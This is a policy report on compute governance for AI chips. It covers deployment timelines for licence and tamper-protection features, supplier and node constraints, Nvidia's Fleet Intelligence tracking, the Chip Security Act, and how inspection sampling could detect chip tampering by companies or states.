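The estimates add up to between 42 and 92 person-years, which 40 people could complete in one to two and a half years if they could divide the work perfectly. Each part depends on the success of earlier ones, but many tasks can run in parallel. Adding people would not shorten the stress tests or wafer processing. The estimate for the enclosure covers adapting existing tamper-evident methods, not inventing a tamper-responsive package.

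### From the first chip to most of the installed base

New accelerators add to the existing stock and gradually make up a larger share of it. An Epoch AI analysis that Petrie and Aarne cite found that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips was doubling every ten months. Suppose every new accelerator has a governance feature from a certain date and owners keep all their older chips. At that rate, the older chips provide 2<sup>−*t*/10</sup> of the total computing power after *t* months. Their share falls to half after ten months and to a tenth after 33.

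The displacement range of 2.7 to 3.9 years fits this calculation. Older chips would hold 11% of the total after 2.7 years and 4% after 3.9 years. Petrie and Aarne count an older generation as displaced when it is no longer useful for frontier development, but it could still do other work.

Nvidia's 2026 results give a rough check on the growth rate. Its data-centre revenue rose 110% in a year, according to Observer, so it doubled in about 11 months. Revenue is an imperfect guide to computing power, because newer chips do more work per dollar while higher prices raise revenue without adding chips. It may become an even worse guide, as *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that rising costs have led the company to revise its pricing for the next financial year.

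| Yearly growth in computing power | Basis | Months until older chips hold half | Months until they hold a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 times | Revenue growth, plus an assumed 30% more computing per dollar | 8 | 28 |
| 2.3 times | Doubling every ten months | 10 | 33 |
| 2.1 times | Revenue growth alone | 11 | 37 |
| 1.5 times | Assumed slowdown | 21 | 68 |

The 2026 figures therefore give no strong reason to change the displacement estimate. A slowdown would matter much more, because it would leave older chips with a tenth of the computing power for more than five and a half years.

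The calculation also assumes that vendors stop making chips without the feature as soon as chips with it arrive. In practice, Rubin accounted for less than a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in its first production quarter, and the company also sold $2.4 billion of Hopper products, from two generations earlier, to China. If a rule applied only to new designs, vendors could keep making older chips without the feature. Extending the rule to every accelerator made after a certain date would prevent this, but vendors might have to halt profitable production lines.

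With the ten-month doubling time, the accelerator with only a licence block would take 36 months to ship, and it would take another 33 months for older chips to fall to a tenth of total computing power, almost six years in all. The version with a protected package would take just over six years, or nearly eight if the research took 36 months. Even in the shorter case, the package would add five months, during which the total computing power of chips without it would grow by about 41%.

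Older chips may also stay in use longer than their share suggests. Observer reports that customers renewing rentals of Hopper chips agreed to pay up to twice the original rate, which gives owners good reason to keep the chips running. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that a large part of the world's computing power will remain outside hardware governance during a long transition.

Old chips can also remain numerous even as their share of the total falls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If all of them kept working, they would be enough for about 200 clusters of 100,000 chips, even once they made up only a tenth of the total. If a treaty had to cover those clusters, its parties would have to update, retrofit, inspect or scrap the old chips.

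The authority would first have to find the chips' owners. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. A vendor could develop licensing firmware within a year and still have no way to make those owners install it.

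## Which vendors and manufacturing nodes can supply each kind

A development schedule is realistic only if the designer can get every part of the feature for the chosen node, and for leading accelerators that depends on only a few companies. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon rely on TSMC for logic wafers. Samsung and Intel also have advanced nodes, but a designer who moved to either would have to replace every macro in the chip. In China, Huawei designs accelerators and SMIC is the leading domestic foundry.

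### What can move to another node

Moving a working licence block from TSMC's N4P to N3P hardly changes its code. Software maps the code to the new cell library, and engineers repeat the layout and timing checks, as they must for the rest of the accelerator.

An OTP memory macro is harder to move from N4P to N3P. Its supplier drew every transistor and wire to fit N4P's design rules, and N3P may not allow some of those shapes. The oxide that an antifuse has to break down may also behave differently. The supplier therefore has to redraw and requalify the block. Moving to another foundry takes the same work, even if both foundries call their process "4 nm".

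The table combines the suppliers' claims from earlier sections with the questions that a buyer would still have to settle.

| Feature | Possible supplier | Where it exists | What a buyer would need to confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence check, counter or timing monitor | Accelerator designer | Any node with a standard-cell library | Speed and layout in the finished chip |
| PUF using SRAM | Synopsys, or the designer | Any node, according to Synopsys | Error rates on the chosen node |
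| OTP memory | eMemory, Synopsys | eMemory: TSMC N7, N6, N5, N5A, N4P and N3P; Synopsys: advanced finFET nodes | Which nodes Synopsys covers; versions for TSMC's 2 nm and for Samsung, Intel and SMIC |
| OTP memory combined with a PUF | eMemory | TSMC N5 and N4P | Versions for newer nodes and other foundries |
| Rewritable memory on the die | TSMC, Samsung | TSMC: 12 nm RRAM and 16 nm MRAM; Samsung: 8 nm MRAM | When 5 nm versions will be ready |
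| Health monitors that resemble tamper sensors | proteanTecs | A customer's test chip on TSMC's 2 nm node | Whether they detect deliberate attacks |
| Mesh over the root of trust | Accelerator designer | Drawn afresh for each node | Whether the pattern needs an exception to the design rules |
| Monitored copper wire on the back | Foundry | A 130 nm prototype | Heat, yield and a factory willing to make it |
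| Sealed package | Packaging firm | Research designs | Cooling at 700 watts or more |

A system can use only nodes that support all its parts. A designer on N3P could combine a licence check with an OTP counter today, because eMemory has qualified OTP memory on that node. Adding MRAM to the die would rule out N3P.

Packages depend more on the assembly line than on the manufacturing node, since one cover could fit dies from several processes if their size and heat output were similar. If packaging limited how many accelerators a vendor could ship, and a new cover made the slowest step take 5% longer, the line would produce 4.8% fewer accelerators. At the sales rate of Rubin's first production quarter, more than $6 billion a month, Nvidia would lose about $300 million a month. It could pay for more machines or use another assembler, but a second plant would have to qualify the package separately.

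### What an open root of trust leaves to the integrator

Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for data-centre chips, shows how much of a security block can be reused in different chips as source code. It contains a small RISC-V processor and circuits for hashing, encryption and digital signatures. It is designed to check firmware and prove identity, not to ration computing, but a licence check needs many of the same circuits. Caliptra also supports ML-DSA, a signature method designed to withstand quantum computers, which would address Petrie's concern about relying only on ECDSA.

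Under the CHIPS Alliance specification, the company that builds Caliptra into its chip (the integrator) has to supply any part that isn't portable because it depends on the manufacturing process.

| Function | In the published code | Left to the integrator |
|---|---|---|
| Running firmware | The processor | SRAM suited to the process |
| Identity | Circuits that derive and use keys | Fuses that hold the secret values |
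| Random numbers | Circuits that process the noise | The physical source of noise |
| Time | Timers | The clock and its stated frequency |
| Debugging | Circuits that erase secrets when debugging starts | The signal that debugging has started |

The SRAM is the easiest of these to provide, because foundries already offer it on every advanced node. Caliptra's processor has 512 KiB of local memory, or about 4.2 million bits. At six transistors per bit, that is 25 million transistors, 0.03% of the number in an H100.

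Only part of a random-number generator can be reused across manufacturing nodes. Caliptra takes the code for its two random-number blocks from OpenTitan, another open-source root of trust, and changes only how they connect to the rest of the system, which is good evidence that the logic can be reused. But the blocks still need a circuit that produces unpredictable electrical noise, and the integrator has to build and measure that circuit on each node. A chip that already has its own random-number generator can use that instead. Either way, an auditor can't judge the quality of the noise from the published code alone.

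Licences that expire depend on accurate timing. Caliptra gets its timer frequency from a setting supplied by the surrounding chip. If that setting were 1 GHz but the clock ran at 500 MHz, a 24-hour licence would last 48 hours. A governance design would have to fix the setting in hardware or compare the clock with another one.

*Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues, 2023), an audit conducted for Microsoft and Google, found a serious flaw at this boundary between Caliptra and the surrounding chip. The early version it examined shared a hashing circuit with the rest of the chip. By interfering with that circuit, a malicious chip could get Caliptra to verify a clean copy of the firmware and then run a different one. The developers fixed this and the other reported flaws within weeks, and version 2.0 reserves the hashing circuit for Caliptra.

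The auditors also objected that Caliptra, at that time, relied on another part of the chip to fetch its firmware and couldn't measure the code that did the fetching. They considered that other part the real root of trust for measuring the chip. An inspector would therefore have needed to review the fetching code as well as Caliptra's own.

In 2023, Caliptra's only protection against fault injection was in its software, which added random delays and counted function calls to detect skipped ones. Kisliakov and colleagues considered such measures of limited value, since an attacker who holds the device can keep trying, and considered hardware defences such as fast voltage sensors in the silicon more effective. An integrator could buy these sensors as a macro designed for the chip's manufacturing node, or generate a timing monitor from standard cells, as He and colleagues did. The timing monitor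 is easier to move between foundries, but someone would still have to calibrate it on the finished chip.

### What Nvidia has deployed

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is the nearest thing to a governance feature in wide use on AI accelerators. It is a monitoring service that relies on keys already in the chips. According to Nvidia, it verifies a GPU in four steps:

1. The customer installs a program, called an agent, on the computer that hosts the GPU.
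2. The agent asks the GPU for measurements of its firmware and configuration, and the GPU signs them with a certificate that leads back to Nvidia's root of trust.
3. The agent sends the signed measurements to Nvidia's attestation service.
4. The service compares them with reference values that Nvidia created when it built the firmware, then reports a pass or a fail.

The service repeats the check daily or on demand. The agent's code is public, so customers can see what it collects. The agent can only read from the machine, so it can't slow or stop a GPU.

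Fleet Intelligence monitors Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but offers attestation only on the last two. Hopper chips have the necessary keys too, since a separate Intel service attests both the H100 and the B200. A company representative told Reuters, according to Tom's Hardware, that Blackwell has more advanced verification features than Hopper. A regulator relying on Fleet Intelligence alone would therefore have weaker evidence about the H100s that make up much of the older stock.

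In its technical description, Nvidia explains how the service checks identity but not how it establishes location. The company told Reuters in December 2025 that the service could show which country a chip was in, Infobae reports. If the service relied on the host's internet address, an owner could fake the location by routing traffic through another country. A timed reply signed by the chip would be much harder to fake.

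#### From an optional tool to a condition of sale

Nvidia first presented its Fleet Intelligence software as an opt-in service for saving energy and finding faults. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in AI) outside the United States to use the software to combat smuggling. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* describes the requirement more narrowly, as applying to "some" overseas providers. These providers would use the software to show the US Commerce Department's auditors which chips they have and where.

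A deployment on 100,000 chips shows that the software works at the scale of a large training cluster. That is only about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's count, though the count includes other vendors' chips. The customers also volunteered, so their experience is weak evidence of how the tool performs when an owner wants to deceive it.

Such an owner could uninstall the agent or disconnect the machine. The missing reports would be a warning, but somebody would then have to find the chips. Nvidia says it will continue to check customers' sites after delivery. According to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*, Nvidia hasn't disclosed how it will enforce the new requirement or what penalties will apply.

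A vendor can refuse further sales to a customer that doesn't cooperate with inspections, as Nvidia reportedly did with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. US authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed smuggled chips to China. Megaspeed says it obeys export laws, and Nvidia says it has found no proof of smuggling. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December that Nvidia's general counsel had put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after Nvidia was unable to carry out some inspections, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Losing access to further sales is a real threat to a cloud company that needs new chips every year, but much less of one to a shell company that buys one shipment and disappears, which is how Transformer describes much of the smuggling trade.

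Huang conceded at the same hearing that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China. He blamed a supply chain in which the final user might be three sales removed from Nvidia. That is a good reason to put the check in the chip, because the chip's key stays the same however many times the computer is resold.

### What industry and legislators say is feasible

Before the Chip Security Act was introduced, its co-sponsor, Representative Bill Foster, proposed in a Reuters interview that regulators make chips trackable and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. He said that much of the tracking technology was already built into Nvidia's chips, and independent experts agreed. The bill that he and seven colleagues introduced on 15 May 2025 concerned the location of chips, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Foster plans to return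 to licensing in a separate bill in 2027.

In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade groups objected to the tracking requirement and asked the House to hold a full review of its technical feasibility before legislating, Transformer reports. The association said again in March 2026 that the requirements might be unworkable.

Eight months later, Nvidia, a member of the association, made its own tracking tool compulsory for some customers. The two positions don't flatly contradict each other, because the Act would go further than Nvidia's tool. It would apply to every maker of advanced AI chips, and The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* says it would oblige them to notify the government of suspected diversion. Nvidia's tool covers only its own products and depends on the customer to install it. But the announcement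 makes it hard to argue that reporting a chip's identity and country is technically infeasible.

The advocates have interests too. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Act, quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop". It complains that the trade groups want proof at global scale before a law, yet oppose the law that would bring about deployment at that scale. Six companies that track shipments of sensitive technology have also endorsed the Act, according to Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*, and they might gain business from it.

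The estimated cost of timed location checks is small. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group cited by Transformer, expects them to need 100 to 500 servers worldwide at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The firmware update might cost less than $1 million. The institute thinks the work could take as little as six months. Since the Act allows 180 days, a vendor would have to meet that shortest estimate to comply this way. If the firmware was late, the vendor could use inspections or sworn statements instead.

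Two unnamed sources told Reuters that Google's parent, Alphabet, tracks the location of its own AI chips to guard against theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. If so, the technology isn't unique to Nvidia. However, Google owns both the chips and the data centres, so it doesn't have to defend its tracking system against the operator.

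This evidence doesn't show that Foster's licensing bill would be equally practical. A location check needs a key and a prompt reply. A licence check also needs protection against replay and a connection to circuits that the owner can't do without. Nvidia is also likely to resist a licence check more strongly. When Chinese authorities questioned the security of its chips in 2025, the company said the chips had no "kill switches" and explained why it thought they were a bad idea.

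### What a treaty would need from Huawei and SMIC

A treaty that covered only accelerators made by TSMC would leave out China's domestic chips. In 2025 Transformer mentioned reported efforts to triple China's AI chip production within a year, but it considered Huawei and other Chinese competitors still far behind in quality and scale. As China gets more of its computing power from its own factories, the other parties can learn less about that computing power from features in Nvidia's chips.

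Huawei could download Caliptra's code and lay it out for a SMIC node without a supplier's help. It would then need SRAM, fuses, a noise source and any sensors for that node. US export controls apply to both Huawei and SMIC, so treaty negotiators couldn't assume that an American supplier such as Synopsys could legally supply these components, and eMemory in Taiwan might face similar limits. Governments could write an exception into the treaty, but China might still refuse to rely on a foreign company's closed design for its chips' security.

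Some of the parts probably exist already. Makers of large accelerators normally use fuses to record which cores they have switched off, so Huawei almost certainly has some form of OTP memory. The negotiators would need to find out whether that memory has enough spare bits for a counter, and whether a chip can write them safely after sale.

The parties could also choose a design that needs fewer special parts. Petrie's main off-switch needs no special memory, and an SRAM PUF could give each chip an identity. Chinese engineers would have to measure the randomness of the off-switch's ring oscillators and the SRAM's error rate on SMIC's process, but they wouldn't have to buy a macro from abroad. The chip would still need a few fuses to disable its factory test modes permanently.

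If both sides used the same published code, each state's experts could study the design before any chips were made. Checking the finished chips would be more sensitive. To confirm that SMIC had built the approved circuits, foreign auditors would need layout files and close-up images of sample dies, which would also reveal how advanced its process was. China would have reason to worry about how others might use that knowledge. The Standard reports that another bill before Congress, the Match Act, would press US allies to restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment for China. TSMC and Nvidia would have similar objections to Chinese auditors.

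The two sides would also have to agree on who signs the licences. China's main cybersecurity regulator has already summoned Nvidia over its chips' verification functions, according to Tom's Hardware, so China is unlikely to accept a key that only the United States controls. If every licence needed both states' signatures, either could shut down the other's accelerators by refusing to sign. They could avoid this by having each state license only its own chips, but then nothing in the chip would limit how many licences a government issued itself. The other side would have to check the signing records against what its inspectors found in the data centres.

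## Whether logic and inspections can replace physical tamper protection

Designers can add a licence block made from standard cells to almost any new accelerator, but nobody has demonstrated a sealed package that can handle 700 watts. Governments would save years if logic backed by inspections could replace physical tamper protection. Researchers disagree about whether it can, partly because they have different uses in mind.

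### Four views of how much protection is enough

Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* comes closest to relying on logic alone, but it doesn't claim that logic makes physical protection unnecessary. Petrie expects thousands of redundant blocks to resist sophisticated attacks without any new manufacturing steps. But he mainly considers attacks by a secret private project, and treats a state openly unlocking its own chips as a more ambitious case. His defences against physical tampering also include secure enclosures, and he suggests hiding some blocks in places that are hard to reach, such as a logic layer inside a memory stack.

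Petrie and Aarne think inspectors can verify how chips have been used as long as nobody could tamper with many of them unnoticed. A promise about future use has to hold even if the owner later decides to break it, so for that they want a tamper response that permanently disables the accelerator.

Ansari sets different standards for different attackers. For companies and well-funded private groups, cheating should cost more than complying. An attack by a state should leave evidence that an inspector can find later, as in nuclear verification.

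His argument comes from his survey of 20 mechanisms. He rates each on a four-step scale from deployable now to speculative, then judges how well it suits domestic regulation, bilateral agreements, multilateral treaties and industry self-regulation. These are his own judgements, based on published work rather than tests. Many of the mechanisms he considers most useful for a treaty, such as on-chip metering and off-switches, still need research. Physical inspection is an exception because he rates it as deployable now.

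This position doesn't fully cover off-switches, which Ansari counts among the core mechanisms for a treaty. An off-switch limits future use, and tamper evidence won't keep it working once the owner no longer cares about being caught.

O'Gara and colleagues are more concerned about time. They consider major changes to accelerators less promising than retrofits because production could take several years to begin.

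### What a sample of 300 chips can find

Suppose an owner has declared 100,000 accelerators and altered 1% of them, and inspectors can always recognise an altered chip. If they inspect 300 chips chosen at random, the chance that all are clean is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%, so they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. The same sample would work almost equally well for a million chips, although 1% would then be 10,000 altered chips rather than 1,000.

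If a fraction *f* of the chips are altered and inspectors recognise an altered chip with probability *d*, the chance of finding at least one altered chip when inspecting *n* chips is 1 − (1 − *fd*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The table applies this formula to the fleet of 100,000.

| Situation | Chance of finding one among 300 | Sample needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% altered, always visible | 95% | 300 |
| 1% altered, visible half the time | 78% | 600 |
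| 1% altered, visible one time in ten | 26% | 3,000 |
| 0.1% altered, always visible | 26% | 3,000 |
| 1% altered, half of them kept from the sample | 78% | 600 |
| 1% altered, all invisible or kept from the sample | 0% | No sample is enough |

#### Alterations that inspectors can't see

Fault injection may leave nothing for inspectors to see. Circuit editing leaves marks inside the die, but inspectors may have to destroy the chip to find them. At $30,000 per accelerator, dismantling 300 would cost $9 million per inspection.

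Ansari reports that Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance for AI audits, the highest of which includes short-notice visits and destructive hardware tests. They judged that level not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. Ansari's "deployable now" rating therefore fits an ordinary data-centre visit better than the inspections this calculation assumes.

A cheaper test is to let a chip's licence run out and see whether the chip stops. This would expose a simple permanent unlock. But an owner could edit the chip so that a hidden command restores normal licence enforcement for the test, or could use temporary faults to bypass enforcement between inspections.

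A tamper-evident cover would let inspectors check 300 chips without destroying any, but it helps only against attacks that have to go through the cover. A voltage glitch enters through the power connections and leaves the cover intact, so the chip also needs sensors on the die and a protected record of their alarms.

Repeated visits help if each one gives inspectors an independent chance of detecting an alteration. If inspectors notice the alteration in one of every ten altered chips they check, 12 monthly samples of 300 chips would have a 97% chance of finding at least one altered chip. More visits won't help if the inspectors' instruments can't detect that kind of alteration.

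#### Chips that inspectors never reach

Petrie and Aarne warn that an owner might report altered chips as "lost". If the owner of 100,000 chips did this with all 1,000 altered ones, inspectors who sampled only the remaining 99,000 would find none of them. Inspectors should therefore choose serial numbers from the full register and investigate every chip that the owner can't produce. A sample of 300 serial numbers would then have a 95% chance of including at least one of the missing chips.

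Honest owners will have missing chips too. If 2% of a fleet were away for repair, a sample of 300 would include about six of them, and an owner could hide altered chips among those reported as under repair. Hardware faults are common in large clusters. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. Inspectors would therefore need access to the repair workshop, and owners would have to keep failed chips until someone had checked them.

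The inspector also has to confirm that the owner has presented the chosen chip and not an untampered spare. The chip can prove this by signing a nonce with its identity key, provided nobody has copied the key. Chips the owner never declared aren't on the register, so no sample drawn from it can include them.

#### Rules that a few altered chips can defeat

Sampling works best when cheating requires altering many chips. To run 1,000 accelerators without licences, for example, an owner has to unlock all 1,000. A limit on cluster size may be much easier to break. O'Gara and colleagues describe an owner who trains one model on several supposedly separate clusters. Each cluster works on different data, and a few compromised devices pass averaged gradients (the adjustments the model needs) between the clusters.

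If ten altered chips among 100,000 were enough for this, a sample of 300 would have only a 3% chance of including one. Inspectors would have to check about 26,000 chips for a 95% chance. For such a rule, they would do better to examine the network equipment and every connection between clusters.

### A cloud company under domestic law

Petrie and Aarne expect a cloud company that wants to train a model beyond its legal limit to involve only a few trusted employees, because any of them might report it. The company might buy knowledge of a firmware flaw that it could later pass off as an accident, or tamper with a small number of chips. But Petrie and Aarne also mention Volkswagen's emissions fraud, in which dozens of employees helped cars pass tests they should have failed, so the risk of whistleblowers doesn't rule out larger schemes.

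Inspections are useful here because the regulator can enter the building, demand records, question staff and impose fines. If the company cares only about money and keeps its gains even when caught, a fine just over 1.05 times the gain is enough to deter it when the chance of detection is 95%. If the chance is 26%, the fine has to be almost four times the gain.

Ansari expects companies to attack mainly through software and firmware. Signed firmware and a root of trust already make such attacks harder. For chips owned by companies, a licence check in firmware or logic, combined with inspections, is probably enough. Tamper-evident packaging would make the inspections more reliable, but a chip that destroys itself would add little protection and create a risk of false alarms.

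### A state that would cheat only in secret

A state has far more resources than a company. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a state could assign hundreds of specialists to a covert programme. It might also have helped to design the chips or their enclosures, which would give it a chance to plant a weakness. For example, its engineers could make sure that a particular kind of laser attack left no trace.

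The state still has reason to fear inspectors, because discovery could end the agreement or lead its rivals to build up their own forces. It doesn't know which chips the inspectors will choose, and each chip it alters increases the risk of being caught. This case best fits Ansari's standard. But the standard depends on evidence that the state can't erase, so logic alone isn't enough. Because some Cold War seals reportedly proved breakable, Petrie and Aarne recommend layers of protection, including seals and the cameras that many data centres already have. They think an owner would struggle to defeat all of these on a large share of its chips without anybody noticing.

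Logic compensates for the inspectors' inability to examine chips that the state has moved to a secret site. Those chips will stop when their allowances run out. To keep using them, the state has to defeat the licence check on each one or divert licences from declared chips.

The authority can also link licensing to inspections. Petrie and Aarne suggest issuing new licences only after auditors have evidence that earlier use followed the rules. A state that delayed an inspection would then start to lose computing power, and the other parties would not have to prove that it had cheated.

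### A state that leaves the agreement openly

Now suppose the state expels the inspectors and announces that it will use its accelerators as it likes. The other parties already know about the breach, so more evidence of tampering is of little use to them. Inspections worked in the previous case because the state wanted to avoid discovery, and it no longer does.

A licence check still has some effect, because the authority can stop issuing licences. Under Petrie's main design, the chips would then use up their allowance within about half a day. After that, the state could assign thousands of technical experts to unlock them, without having to hide damaged chips or keep the work small.

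The protection has to meet a much harder test once a state has openly left the agreement. Inspectors can expose a secret cheat by finding just one altered chip among 300, but stopping a state that has left requires the lock to hold on most of its chips. If the state ruined half of its 100,000 accelerators while unlocking the rest, it would still have 50,000 usable ones.

Thousands of logic blocks could make an attack very slow, but only if the blocks share no flaw. A tamper response adds a separate obstacle because a failed attempt can destroy the chip, but a state could probably get past that too. The response's value depends on how many chips survive the attack and how long the attack takes, and nobody has measured either on an accelerator.

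Earlier inspections can help a little with this problem. A state that planned to leave the agreement would want to practise unlocking real chips first, and inspectors might notice the missing or damaged ones. That could warn the other parties, but it wouldn't keep the remaining chips locked after the state left.

### Who controls the lock

A lock that still works after a state leaves an agreement also gives power to whoever issues the licences. Ansari cites a warning from the computing governance researchers Lennart Heim, Markus Anderljung and Haydn Belfield that intrusive controls could infringe civil liberties, and that central control over computing could entrench existing inequalities of power.

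In an assessment that Ansari quotes, Heim and other colleagues found that secure areas inside processors couldn't yet verify the details of a workload unless somebody looked at the customer's code or data. Such checks may improve, but a licence system that relied on them now would involve either weak verification or intrusive access.

These objections favour tamper evidence over remote control. Ansari notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency works with the consent of member states and can't switch off their nuclear plants remotely. A state might accept inspectors who can only report what they find long before it accepts a mechanism that lets a rival disable its chips. Without remote control, the treaty would have no technical protection against a state that openly withdrew, and the other parties would have to rely on early warning and their own response.

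### Introducing logic first

O'Gara and colleagues' concern about redesign applies most strongly to a new package. A vendor can add a small, tested licence block to an accelerator it was going to design anyway.

Authorities could therefore follow the staged plan from Aarne, Fist and Withers, which starts with firmware licences, and require licence blocks and identity keys in the next available designs. Petrie and Aarne propose a similar staged approach to physical protection. They would first adapt existing tamper-evident methods, which data centres could use within one to three years. Defending against openly hostile states might become a separate project, perhaps for governments with classified knowledge of hardware security. Petrie and Aarne expect companies to develop some tamper resistance anyway, to protect their AI models from theft.

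Starting with imperfect logic is easier to justify because accelerators are replaced quickly. O'Gara and colleagues assume a working life of about three years, or a new generation every two. If each generation fixes the known flaws, attackers have to find new ones. They gain much more from an attack if vendors reuse a faulty block in every new chip or owners keep old chips running.

The main danger is that governments might treat the first stage as sufficient. Ansari warns that a false sense of security could delay stronger protection. Governments can require these features because advanced chipmaking is concentrated in a few companies, but he expects that concentration to weaken by about 2032 in a pessimistic case or 2036 in an optimistic one. He estimates that development and deployment would take five and a half to eight years, so a programme that began in late 2026 would finish between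 2032 and 2034. Research on packages would therefore have to start at the same time as the work on logic, even if the packages shipped years later.
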